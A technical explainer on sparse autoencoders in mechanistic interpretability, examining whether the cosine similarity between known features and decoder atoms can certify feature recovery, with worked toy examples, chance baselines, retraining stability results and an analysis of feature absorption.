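# Can decoder alignment certify that a sparse autoencoder has recovered a model's features?

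## What a sparse autoencoder is supposed to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE with 16 million directions for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers chose those sizes, and nobody knows how many features either model has.

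Researchers often check the learned directions geometrically. They take a direction they already know, find the learned direction closest to it, and call the feature "recovered" if the cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeds some threshold. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this as the conventional way to score recovery. How much such a match proves depends on what there was to recover.

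### Activations as sparse sums

At each layer, and for each position in the input text, a language model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 entries. Reading the entries one at a time works badly, because a single entry (a "neuron") often responds to several unrelated things. Work on SAEs therefore assumes that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, and that every activation x is a weighted sum of them:

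x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ + noise

Each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ of length one and a coefficient zᵢ that varies from input to input. The coefficient is zero when the property is absent. Here, "sparse" means that nearly all the coefficients are zero for any one input. The features with nonzero coefficients on a given input form that input's support.

The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions include models that seem to arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which a single direction with a coefficient can't represent. The sparse sum is therefore a generous assumption, but we grant it because certifying recovery is hard even when the sum holds exactly.

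The number of features m may be much larger than the number of dimensions d, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can use these if it tolerates some interference, meaning that measuring an activation along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The coherence of a set of directions measures the worst overlap, as the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues point out, neurons can respond to several things at once even when there are no more features than neurons.

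Sparsity makes the arrangement workable. Suppose that a model has a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs only about 920 dimensions to recover the features' coefficients, while a fixed linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer, with 4,096 dimensions, falls between the two, so its activations could hold all the information about which features are active without any linear map being able to retrieve it.

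### The encoder and the decoder

Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing worked on sparse coding long before SAEs. Given a set of directions, sparse coding finds the few coefficients that best reconstruct each data point. Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem for every data point, which takes a lot of compute at the scale of a language model. An SAE instead trains an encoder to produce the coefficients in a single pass, which is called amortised inference. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as an approximation, because the encoder may not return the best sparse code that the directions allow.

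In the basic design the encoder turns an activation into a code, a list of n coefficients,

c(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ + b′

The vectors aⱼ are the columns of the decoder matrix. Each has length one and is called an atom. The offset b′ is the same for every input. Training adjusts W, b, the atoms and b′ together to minimise

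‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes coefficients towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but the gradient of that penalty is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it.

The atoms need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without any gain in sparsity. For example, doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rescaling the atoms to length one after each training step prevents this. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead leaves the lengths free and multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

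The L1 penalty grows with the size of a coefficient even when the feature is plainly present, so it biases coefficients downwards. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty. Its encoder computes Wx + b, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the designer fixes the number of active atoms directly. Other variants learn a separate threshold for each atom. In all of them, the decoder's atoms are candidates for the feature directions vᵢ, and the encoder's coefficients are candidates for the zᵢ.

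### One activation, worked through

A network with three features and two dimensions is small enough to compute by hand. Let the feature directions be

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), v₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

with coefficients that are never negative, and no noise. Suppose that the decoder is perfect: its three atoms are exactly v₁, v₂ and v₃. For the encoder, take the simplest choice, in which the rows of W are the atoms themselves and every bias is zero.

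An activation that contains only feature 2, at strength 2, is x = (−1.2, 1.6). Multiplying it by the three rows gives −1.2, 2 and −0.56. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the code is (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns x exactly. The same is true of any activation with a single active feature, because the three directions have negative dot products with each other, so the interference is always negative.

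Now let feature 1 be active at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 1. The activation is x = (2.4, 0.8), the three products are 2.4, −0.8 and −2.08, and the code is (2.4, 0, 0). Feature 2 is present and an atom points exactly along it, yet that atom has a coefficient of zero. Feature 2 contributed +1 to that atom's product, and interference from feature 1 contributed −1.8. The decoder returns (2.4, 0), with a squared error of 0.64.

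The code (3, 1, 0) rebuilds x perfectly from the same three atoms, so the atoms don't cause the failure. An encoder with rows (1, 0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25) gives 3, 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into this code. But when features 2 and 3 are both active at strength 1, x is (−1.2, 0) and the new encoder returns all zeros, whereas the original one finds both features at a reduced strength of 0.72.

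No choice of weights gives the correct coefficient in every case. When features 1 and 2 are active, the correct coefficient for feature 1 is x₁ + 0.75x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of x. When features 1 and 3 are active, it is x₁ − 0.75x₂. A ReLU unit applies the same weights to every input, so it cannot be right in both cases.

The correct code also does not always have the lowest training loss. For x = (2.4, 0.8), the code that omits feature 2 has a loss of 0.64 + 2.4λ, and the correct code has a loss of 4λ. When λ exceeds 0.4, the code that omits feature 2 has the lower loss, even though that feature is present.

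### Two parts that can fail separately

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this limit. When signals with two or more active features are compressed into fewer dimensions but remain recoverable in principle, an encoder made of one linear map and a pointwise nonlinearity must fall short of the best sparse code on some of them. They then measured the shortfall on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored coefficients and directions separately, pairing the learned ones with the true ones and averaging the correlations. Even when they gave the SAE the true directions and trained only the encoder, a more elaborate encoder matched the true coefficients almost 10% better than the SAE's, and optimising the code separately for each input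 did better still.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a problem in the decoder. They kept the atoms of trained SAEs fixed and replaced the encoder with an iterative solver that computes each code from scratch. Recovery barely improved, because many atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. With the true directions, the same solver worked well at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features. They conclude that learning the directions is the bottleneck. This does not contradict O'Neill and colleagues, who removed that bottleneck by supplying the directions. Neither result shows that the other half of the SAE works well.

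When features are nested, a well-trained encoder may have to differ from its decoder. Suppose a child feature ("mentions a dog") is active only when its parent ("mentions an animal") is. In a simplified model of training, *Tree SAE* (2026) derives that the child's encoder row turns away from the parent's direction until the two are almost perpendicular, so the row is no longer a good estimate of the child's own direction. Some researchers prevent such differences by using tied weights, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does. These force each encoder row to equal its atom, which may make reconstruction worse. A tied encoder can still produce wrong codes, as the one in the worked example did when it missed feature 2.

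"Recovering a feature" therefore covers two things. Direction recovery means that some atom points along vᵢ, within a stated tolerance. Support recovery means that some atom is active on the same inputs as the feature, within a stated error rate. Barez and colleagues define an SAE as recovering the process behind the activations only if it recovers both the true directions and the true coefficients, up to reordering and rescaling. Decoder alignment, the cosine similarity between a known feature and its best-matching atom, depends only on the atoms and not on the encoder.

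### What an observer has, and what would count as a certificate

Synthetic data lets an experimenter check both kinds of recovery directly. The experimenter picks the directions, draws the coefficients, sums the directions weighted by those coefficients to make activations, and trains an SAE on the result. Because every vᵢ and zᵢ is known, the experimenter can compare the SAE's atoms with the directions, and its codes with the coefficients on each input.

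The observer of a real model has only the activations, the atoms and the codes, and can collect more activations or train more SAEs. The observer doesn't know the true directions, how many there are, or their coefficients. At best, the observer has a short list of known features, which are directions obtained without the SAE. Some come from planting a direction in the model. Others come from labelled examples, often through a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activation. A probe can predict a property well without pointing along the direction that the network uses, so a high cosine between an atom and a probe's direction shows only that two estimates agree.

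This observer wants a certificate, which is a test that uses only what the observer has and guarantees a stated conclusion, under stated assumptions, whenever the SAE passes. Classical sparse recovery theory provides an example. If a code with k nonzero coefficients exactly rebuilds an activation from a set of atoms with coherence μ, and k is smaller than ½(1 + 1/μ), then every other code that exactly rebuilds the activation from those atoms has more nonzero coefficients. The observer can compute k and μ, and so can check whether this guarantee applies.

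In the worked example μ is 0.6, so the bound is 1.33 and the certificate covers only codes with one active atom. It does not cover the code (3, 1, 0), even though no other code for the same vector has at most two active atoms and no negative coefficients. A code that fails the test may therefore still be recoverable, and Shi and colleagues caution that the limits of a coherence-based proof are not limits on recovery. The guarantee also takes the atoms as given, so it would hold even if they had nothing to do with the network's features.

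Most of the evidence researchers report about SAEs is weaker than certification. An atom is more likely to correspond to something real if a description of it predicts when it will be active on unseen text, or if an edit along it changes the model's output in the expected way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank such findings from weak to stronger and treat recovery as a separate endpoint from reconstruction. These findings can together make a good case for a conclusion that may still be false. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that current evaluation metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

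Suppose every known feature on an observer's list has an atom whose cosine with it is close to 1. Are those atoms necessarily active when the features are present and inactive when they are absent? If not, can someone who has only activations, atoms and codes compute anything that would show whether the atoms behave this way?

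## What a high cosine similarity shows

In symbols, the decoder alignment of feature i, or its score, is

sᵢ = the largest of |a₁ · vᵢ|, …, |aₙ · vᵢ|

The absolute value treats an atom and its exact opposite as equally good matches. A score of 1 means some atom lies exactly on the feature's line. Scores a little below 1 allow larger errors than one might expect. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26°, and an atom at that angle has a component of length 0.44 perpendicular to the feature. That component may point along a second feature, in which case the atom is a mixture of the two.

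### From one feature to a whole dictionary

Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture introduced the score to SAE research in a 2022 report. They tested whether an autoencoder with an L1 penalty would find the directions used to generate a toy dataset or merely reconstruct the data well. To make the data, they drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and summed a few at a time, making some features more frequent than others and some likely to occur together. Because an autoencoder can learn the right directions in any order, they matched each feature with its most similar atom and averaged the cosine similarities over the features, which gives the mean max cosine similarity.

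The autoencoder recovered almost all the directions, which surprised Sharkey and colleagues. It did so across a nearly tenfold range of penalties and with one to eight times as many atoms as features. The average includes only the atom that best matches each feature, so it works for dictionaries of any size, but it can be high even if thousands of atoms correspond to nothing. Sharkey and colleagues did not know the true directions in a small language model, so they applied the same formula to two SAEs of different sizes to measure how closely the SAEs agree with each other.

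One atom can also be the best match for several features. Suppose two features are perpendicular, one atom lies halfway between them, and a second atom is perpendicular to both. Each feature's best cosine is 0.71, so the average is 0.71. One-to-one matching pairs each atom with only one feature, so one of the features is matched to the second atom, with a cosine of 0, and the average drops to 0.35.

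Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compute this version in *SynthSAEBench* with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 atoms because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it has atoms. The average then covers 4,096 pairs, so even a perfect score would leave 12,288 features without an atom.

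Current papers use both versions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* takes the best cosine for each of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the one-to-one average as a measure of an SAE's true quality and tests other benchmarks against it. It also has a separate score for when atoms are active. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also matches one to one and scores the coefficients separately.

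An MCC of 0.9 could describe either an SAE's directions or its codes, because papers use the abbreviation for different measures. *SynthSAEBench* uses it for mean correlation coefficient, which measures directions, while *Beyond SAEs* uses it for mean coefficient correlation, which measures the codes.

A last variant, used in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026), counts a feature as recovered if its score reaches a threshold t. The feature recovery rate is the fraction of features that do. The paper uses this rate on synthetic data to test a training method for which it also proves a recovery theorem. The rate depends on t, which should be higher than the scores random atoms would achieve.

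### The score that chance produces

Suppose that the n atoms are random directions in d dimensions, unrelated to the feature v. The cosine between v and one such atom a averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance, in the sense that E[exp(t a·v)] ≤ exp(t²/2d) for every t. The exponential of the largest cosine is at most the sum of the exponentials of all n, so for any positive t

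exp(t · E[largest cosine]) ≤ E[exp(t · largest cosine)] ≤ n · exp(t²/2d)

Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing t = √(2d ln n) gives

E[largest cosine] ≤ √(2 ln n / d)

For 256 atoms in 64 dimensions, the bound is 0.42 and the typical value is about 0.35. Using absolute cosines raises the bound to 0.44, because each atom then counts as two directions and n becomes 2n. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the width of the activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the bound without absolute values is only about 0.09.

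Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an exact formula for the overlap between random features, which also applies to random atoms. The squared cosine between two random directions follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. The probability that all n absolute cosines are below x is the probability that a single one is, raised to the power n. For their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the average largest overlap is about 0.15, and the bound above gives 0.16. Their approximation √(ln n / d) omits the bound's factor of 2 and gives 0.11, so it underestimates the chance overlap. For the 3,200-atom SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the exact formula gives a typical chance score of 0.36.

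These figures assume that atoms can point in any direction. If the feature and all 16,384 atoms lay within a 64-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the bound would be 0.55. Trained atoms tend to point in the directions where activations vary most, so a fairer baseline is the score of random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations.

When training starts, atoms already align with features by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough random atoms, every feature has its own atom with a cosine of at least roughly √(2 ln(n/m) / d), and their recovery theorem relies on this initial alignment. A score well above chance therefore suggests that training moved an atom towards the feature, but the same atom may be just as close to another feature.

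### When an atom can match only one feature

A high enough threshold prevents an atom from matching more than one feature. Because the score uses absolute cosines, it ignores the vectors' signs and depends only on the angle between their lines, which is at most 90°. If θ is the smallest angle between the lines of any two features, an atom whose absolute cosine with one feature exceeds cos(θ/2) cannot exceed that threshold with any other.

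To prove this, suppose an atom a has an absolute cosine similarity above cos(θ/2) with two features, vᵢ and vⱼ. We can make both cosines positive by reversing a feature's direction where necessary. The angle from a to each feature is then less than θ/2, so by the triangle inequality for angles, the angle between the two features is less than θ. This contradicts the definition of θ as the smallest angle between any two feature lines.

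No lower threshold would work, because an atom halfway between the lines of the two closest features has an absolute cosine of exactly cos(θ/2) with both. In the three-feature network from the previous section, the closest lines are those of v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Their absolute cosine is 0.6, so θ is 53° and the threshold is 0.894. The atom (0.894, −0.447) has an absolute cosine of 0.894 with both features.

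The threshold also equals √((1 + μ)/2), where μ is the coherence. It is 0.71 when all features are perpendicular and 0.975 when the closest two have a cosine of 0.9. A fixed cutoff of 0.9 guarantees a unique match only if the coherence is below 0.62. Anyone with a list of known features can compute the list's coherence, but a feature missing from the list may be closer to a listed feature than any other listed feature is.

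Chen and colleagues use a stricter threshold, cos(arccos(μ)/3). This corresponds to a cone around each feature whose half-angle is a third of the smallest angle between features, so the cones cannot touch. For μ = 0.5, the smallest angle is 60°, so uniqueness requires a cosine above cos 30° = 0.866, while Chen and colleagues require cos 20° = 0.940.

However, the definition can count one atom as recovering two features, because it uses absolute cosines to test atoms but signed cosines to compute μ. Two features that point in nearly opposite directions therefore count as far apart in μ but close together in the test. In the three-feature network, every pair of features has a negative cosine. The largest is −0.28, which gives a threshold of cos(106°/3) = 0.815. The atom halfway between the lines of features 1 and 2 has an absolute cosine of 0.894 with both, so it counts as recovering both.

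Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, identified the gap and constructed a starker case. In it, two features lie on lines 30° apart but point in nearly opposite directions, so their signed cosine is −0.866 and the threshold falls to 0.643. An atom that matches the first feature exactly has an absolute cosine of 0.866 with the second, so the second counts as recovered too.

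Either convention is safe if both steps use it. With absolute cosines, the stricter threshold is cos(θ/3), which always exceeds cos(θ/2). With signed cosines, the same proof works using ordinary angles between directions. Signed cosines suit most SAEs better, because their coefficients can't be negative and so an atom that points away from a feature can't help reconstruct it.

### How stable a "recovered" verdict is

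Tajfar and Tajfar also examined whether such a verdict holds after retraining the SAE. They drew 384 random features in 100 dimensions and kept them fixed. Each data point was the sum of three random features, rescaled to length one. They trained SAEs with 1,024 atoms and tied weights, using Chen and colleagues' method, which adjusts each atom's bias to control how often it is active. Three runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial atoms and the data points drawn for training. The closest feature lines were 66° apart, so uniqueness required a score above 0.839. Chen and colleagues' threshold was 0.927, and the sign problem did not arise for these features.

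| Seed | Training steps | Score at least 0.8 | Score at least 0.9 | Score at least 0.927 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 100.0% | 83.6% | 67.5% | 0.9348 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 97.7% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.9017 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 99.5% | 84.6% | 68.8% | 0.9339 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.9067 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 99.7% | 84.9% | 65.6% | 0.9325 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 97.4% | 64.3% | 21.9% | 0.9013 |

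After 10,000 steps, either 98% or 25% of the features counted as recovered by the same SAE, depending on the threshold. The mean score varied little between seeds, with a spread of 0.0054. But at the 0.927 threshold, 55% of the features (213 of 384) counted as recovered in only one or two of the three runs.

The recovery rate hides most of this turnover, because gains and losses cancel. Seeds 0 and 2 recovered 96 and 84 features, a difference of 12, but 134 features were recovered in only one of the two runs and only 23 in both. Two lists of those sizes drawn at random would share 21 on average. In this experiment, knowing that one run had recovered a feature was almost no help in predicting whether the other would. Scores bunched just below the threshold, so small differences in angle determined whether a feature counted as recovered. The 0.8 threshold avoids that problem, but it is too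 low to guarantee that each atom matches only one feature.

Tajfar and Tajfar then derived certificates guaranteeing that a verdict survives a given change of dictionary. Suppose the best atom in the first SAE is at an angle α from the feature, and the nearest atom in the second SAE is at an angle β from that atom. By the triangle inequality, the second SAE has an atom within α + β of the feature. If α + β is at most arccos t, both SAEs recover the feature. At t = 0.927 the limit is 22°, so an atom 10° from the feature with a counterpart 11° from that atom meets this condition.

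A simpler version subtracts the distance between the two atoms from the first atom's cosine. This bound is more conservative. In the same example, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.79, which is too low to certify the feature. Similar certificates exist for features that stay unrecovered.

Another result limits how much the recovery rate can change between two SAEs. For any margin γ, the net change in the number of recovered features is at most the number of features with scores within γ of the threshold, plus a count of well-aligned atoms that have no counterpart within γ in the other SAE. This bound needs the uniqueness theorem, which ensures that each of these atoms accounts for at most one lost or gained feature.

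The first tests of the certificates used artificial dictionaries, made from noisy copies of the features and random atoms, with further noise then added. The certificates were never wrong, but the angle certificate covered fewer features as the added noise increased. Without added noise, it covered all 141 features that the dictionary recovered at 0.927. With noise of about a tenth of an atom's length, it covered 96.5 on average, and at three tenths only 15.

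No feature in the trained SAEs received a "recovered" certificate, either between seeds or between 5,000 and 10,000 steps of the same run. Some features received a "not recovered" certificate between the two checkpoints, but only where the second dictionary had no atom near the feature, so the certificate restated the feature's low score. The bound on the recovery rate held but was loose. Between seeds at 10,000 steps, it allowed net changes of 107 to 156 features at the 0.927 threshold, while the actual changes were 12 to 43.

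High-dimensional geometry helps explain the failure. Two atoms can each be 22° from a feature, with errors in unrelated directions. In 100 dimensions those errors will be nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the atoms is about 0.927² = 0.86, an angle of 31°. The certificate allows 22° in total, including the first atom's own error. Tajfar and Tajfar found that atoms near a feature typically moved 21° to 22° between the two checkpoints, while the typical feature was only 3° to 4.5° from the threshold.

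Even with better-behaved SAEs, these would not be certificates for an observer, because computing α requires the feature's true direction. Anyone with that direction and both SAEs can score the second SAE directly. The certificates would save work if someone could bound, before training the second SAE, how far atoms will move. Tajfar and Tajfar leave this as an open problem. They tested only small synthetic dictionaries, so the 55% figure is not an estimate for language models.

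### What the score can establish

Suppose the feature's true direction is known. If the largest cosine between it and any atom is below t, no atom lies within arccos t of the feature, so the SAE has not recovered the direction at that tolerance. The SAE may still represent the feature with several atoms. For example, the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) each have cosine 0.8 with the feature (1, 0), but their sum points exactly along it.

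A high score shows that the SAE has recovered the direction of the feature tested. Extending that conclusion to other features requires a representative sample. If 60 features drawn at random from the full list all passed, an experimenter could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the list would fail. This works for synthetic data, where the full list is known. In a real model, the known features are the ones somebody thought to plant or label, and an SAE may recover those better than the rest.

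Both conclusions also depend on the accuracy of the known direction. Suppose a probe's direction is 15° from the true one and the threshold for success is a cosine of 0.9. An atom with a cosine of 0.95 to the probe could be as far as 33° from the feature, a cosine of 0.84, which would make it a false success. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to the probe could be as close as 22° to the feature, a cosine of 0.93, which would make it a false failure. To rule out such errors, the observer needs a limit on the probe's angular error, which high accuracy on labelled examples does not provide.

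Even if a decoder direction is exactly right and scores 1, replacing all the weights of a separate encoder with random numbers would not change the score, although the atoms would then be active on quite different inputs.

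## Recovering a direction and recovering when a feature is active

Random encoder weights are an artificial way to make an atom active on different inputs from its feature. Ordinary training can cause the same mismatch, because an SAE sometimes reaches a lower loss when an atom is inactive on inputs that contain its feature. Showing this requires a score that measures activity as exactly as cosine similarity measures direction.

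### A score for activity

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defines both kinds of recovery with a threshold η. An SAE recovers a feature's direction if some atom has a cosine similarity above η with it. It recovers the feature's activity if, for some atom j and cutoff τ, cⱼ > τ predicts zᵢ > 0 across inputs with an F1 score above η. The second condition is a precise form of support recovery.

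F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the atom's active inputs that contain the feature. Recall is the share of the feature's inputs on which the atom is active. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 excludes inputs where neither the feature nor the atom is active. This matters because features are rare. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, an atom that is never active agrees with it on the other 99%, but the atom's recall and F1 are both 0. An atom that is always active has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02. The examples below use a cutoff of τ = 0.

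### A parent, a child and two atoms

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂, and each has a coefficient of 1 when active. The child is active half the time that the parent is, and never without it. For example, the parent might be "starts with S" and the child "is the word *short*". The only possible activations are zero, v₁ and v₁ + v₂, and the last two are equally common.

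An SAE with two atoms could use the true pair, v₁ and v₂, with codes (1, 0) when the parent is active alone and (1, 1) when the child is active too. It could also use v₁ and u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, with codes (1, 0) and (0, √2). Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, and both have an L1 penalty of λ when the parent is active alone. When the child is active too, the penalty is 2λ for the true pair and √2λ, or about 1.41λ, for the other pair, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

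Under an L1 penalty, lowering each active coefficient by λ/2 from its exact-reconstruction value reduces the loss slightly. The loss on the joint activation is then 2λ − λ²/2 with the true pair and √2λ − λ²/4 with the other, which is still lower for every λ below 2. At λ = 2 the penalty would reduce the parent's coefficient to zero.

No dictionary of any size has a lower loss than v₁ and u. By the triangle inequality, a sum of unit-length atoms with non-negative coefficients is never longer than the sum of the coefficients. Reconstructing a vector of length L therefore adds a penalty of at least λL, with equality only if an atom points along the vector. The atoms v₁ and u point along the two activations, so they reach this minimum. The argument still holds when the coefficients shrink. Adding v₂ as a third atom would not change the lowest loss, and the best codes would never use it, so the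 child would have a cosine of 1 with an atom that is never active.

A single ReLU layer can produce these codes. Give atom v₁ the encoder row v₁ − v₂ and atom u the row √2v₂, with biases of zero. On the activation v₁ the products are 1 and 0, and on v₁ + v₂ they are 0 and √2. Biases of −λ/2 supply the small reduction in the coefficients as well, so this SAE reaches the lowest possible loss exactly. Its scores are:

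| Feature | Best atom | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine ≥ 0.9? | F1 ≥ 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | v₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | yes | no |
| Child | u | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

A researcher who requires a cosine of 0.9 would report that the SAE recovered the parent and missed the child. One who requires an F1 of 0.8 would report the opposite on both. (If the activations had instead come from two features along v₁ and u that never occur together, the same SAE would be exactly right.)

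The same two atoms are optimal when the child is present on any fraction q of the parent's inputs strictly between 0 and 1, not just on half of them. At q = 0.9, atom v₁ has a recall of only 0.1 for the parent and an F1 of 0.18, while atom u is active on 90% of the parent's inputs and has an F1 of 0.95. By the definitions above, the SAE recovers the parent's direction with v₁ and its activity with u. Treating one atom as the feature therefore requires applying both thresholds to that atom.

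### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption. The child's atom absorbs the parent's direction, and the parent's atom does not fire wherever the child is present. The paper distinguishes this from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a "math" atom with atoms for algebra, geometry and so on. Splitting is fairly easy to anticipate, but absorption leaves gaps in the parent atom's firing that nobody would guess from a description of the atom. A LessWrong post, *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically*, gives the example of an atom for deceptive behaviour that does not fire for deception on Mondays.

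*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, another LessWrong post, attributes the effect to the combination of co-occurring features and pressure towards sparsity. *C²R* (2026) states this for coefficients of any size. A single atom carrying both features needs a coefficient of √(z₁² + z₂²), while separate atoms need z₁ + z₂ in total, so at equal reconstruction quality the L1 penalty favours absorption. TopK also favours it, because the code uses one of its k places instead of two, which frees the other for something else.

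One atom can replace two exactly only if z₁ and z₂ keep a fixed ratio. When they vary, absorption becomes partial. Whenever z₁ is at least z₂,

z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ = (z₁ − z₂)v₁ + √2z₂u

The right-hand side still has a lower L1 cost, by about 0.59z₂, and the encoder above (with zero biases) produces exactly these coefficients. But atom v₁ now stays active, at a reduced strength, as long as the parent is stronger than the child. If that holds on every input, its recall is 1, compared with 0.5 when the coefficients were equal. The SAE has the same weights in both cases, so no score computed from its decoder could distinguish them.

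Theorists disagree about whether absorption is a global minimum of the training objective or only a local one. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves, under stated conditions, that the global minima correspond to correct recovery and that absorption occurs at spurious local minima. The nested example with an L1 penalty must fall outside those conditions, because its global minimum is the absorbing pair. Without the penalty, both pairs have zero error.

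Real training may reach neither the merged solution nor the true dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying how many of the features formed parent–child pairs. An atom counted as a merge if, like u, it was close to a mixture of two features but not to either one. None of the SAEs contained a merge, even when every feature belonged to a pair, and none recovered the full dictionary. The typical feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, above the 0.35 that random atoms would reach but far from a match, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Another 3,300 runs with a more usual optimiser also produced no merges and no full recoveries. The nested example therefore shows which solution is optimal under the objective, but training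 does not always find that solution.

Absorption is also hard to detect without knowing the parent in advance. *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* searched for it in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B by looking for pairs of atoms that were never active on the same token but had similar effects on later layers, as two atoms affected by absorption would be expected to. The measure did not separate absorption from other cases, such as two atoms that each respond to a different single token and so can never be active together.

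### Right about activity, wrong about direction

In the nested example the child's atom is 45° from its feature and still has perfect F1. The angle can be much larger. Peng and colleagues point out that when a child is active only with its parent, any t ≥ 0 gives

z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ = (z₁ + tz₂)v₁ + z₂(v₂ − tv₁)

The coefficients on the right are zero on exactly the same inputs as those on the left, so both features keep an F1 of 1. But the child's new direction has a cosine of 1/√(1 + t²) with v₂. At t = 3 that is 0.32, which is no better than chance in a small enough space. Absorption is the case t = −1, where the parent's coefficient becomes z₁ − z₂ and can reach zero.

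An L1 penalty discourages positive values of t. At t = 1, the coefficients for the joint activation in the example add up to 3.41, compared with 2 for the true pair. A TopK encoder with k = 2 does not discourage positive values, since two atoms are active whatever the value of t. For nested features, Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem therefore guarantees recovery of when a feature is active, but not of its direction.

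A parent feature can also disappear as an SAE gains atoms and return as it gains more. Peng and colleagues describe a "pet" feature that always occurs with exactly one of two children, "cat" or "dog". If the SAE has only one atom for this family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a smaller share of each child. This atom is active on every pet input, so it matches the parent's activity but not quite its direction. With two atoms, the best choices are pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, and no atom is active for pets in general. With three, the SAE can represent the parent and both children separately, if the code may use two atoms at a time.

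### When the two kinds of recovery coincide

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives conditions under which recovering a feature's direction coincides with recovering when it is active. It analyses the ideal objective with unlimited data, so the failures it derives cannot be due to a poor optimiser or a small sample. It models features as fixed directions with positive coefficients and measures how much of the residual's projection onto a candidate atom lies above the sparsity threshold.

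Suppose the rest of the code leaves a residual r. For the loss used here, the best coefficient for a new atom a is a·r − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, and adding the atom lowers the loss by the square of this coefficient. A new atom therefore lowers the loss along any direction onto which large residuals project strongly, whether or not that direction belongs to a feature.

In the parent and child example, with a very small λ and only one atom available, the direction with the greatest reward is 0.85v₁ + 0.53v₂. This atom is active on all of the parent's inputs, so the parent passes on F1 and fails on cosine, the reverse of its result with two atoms. The paper describes splitting and this kind of merging as static properties of the objective.

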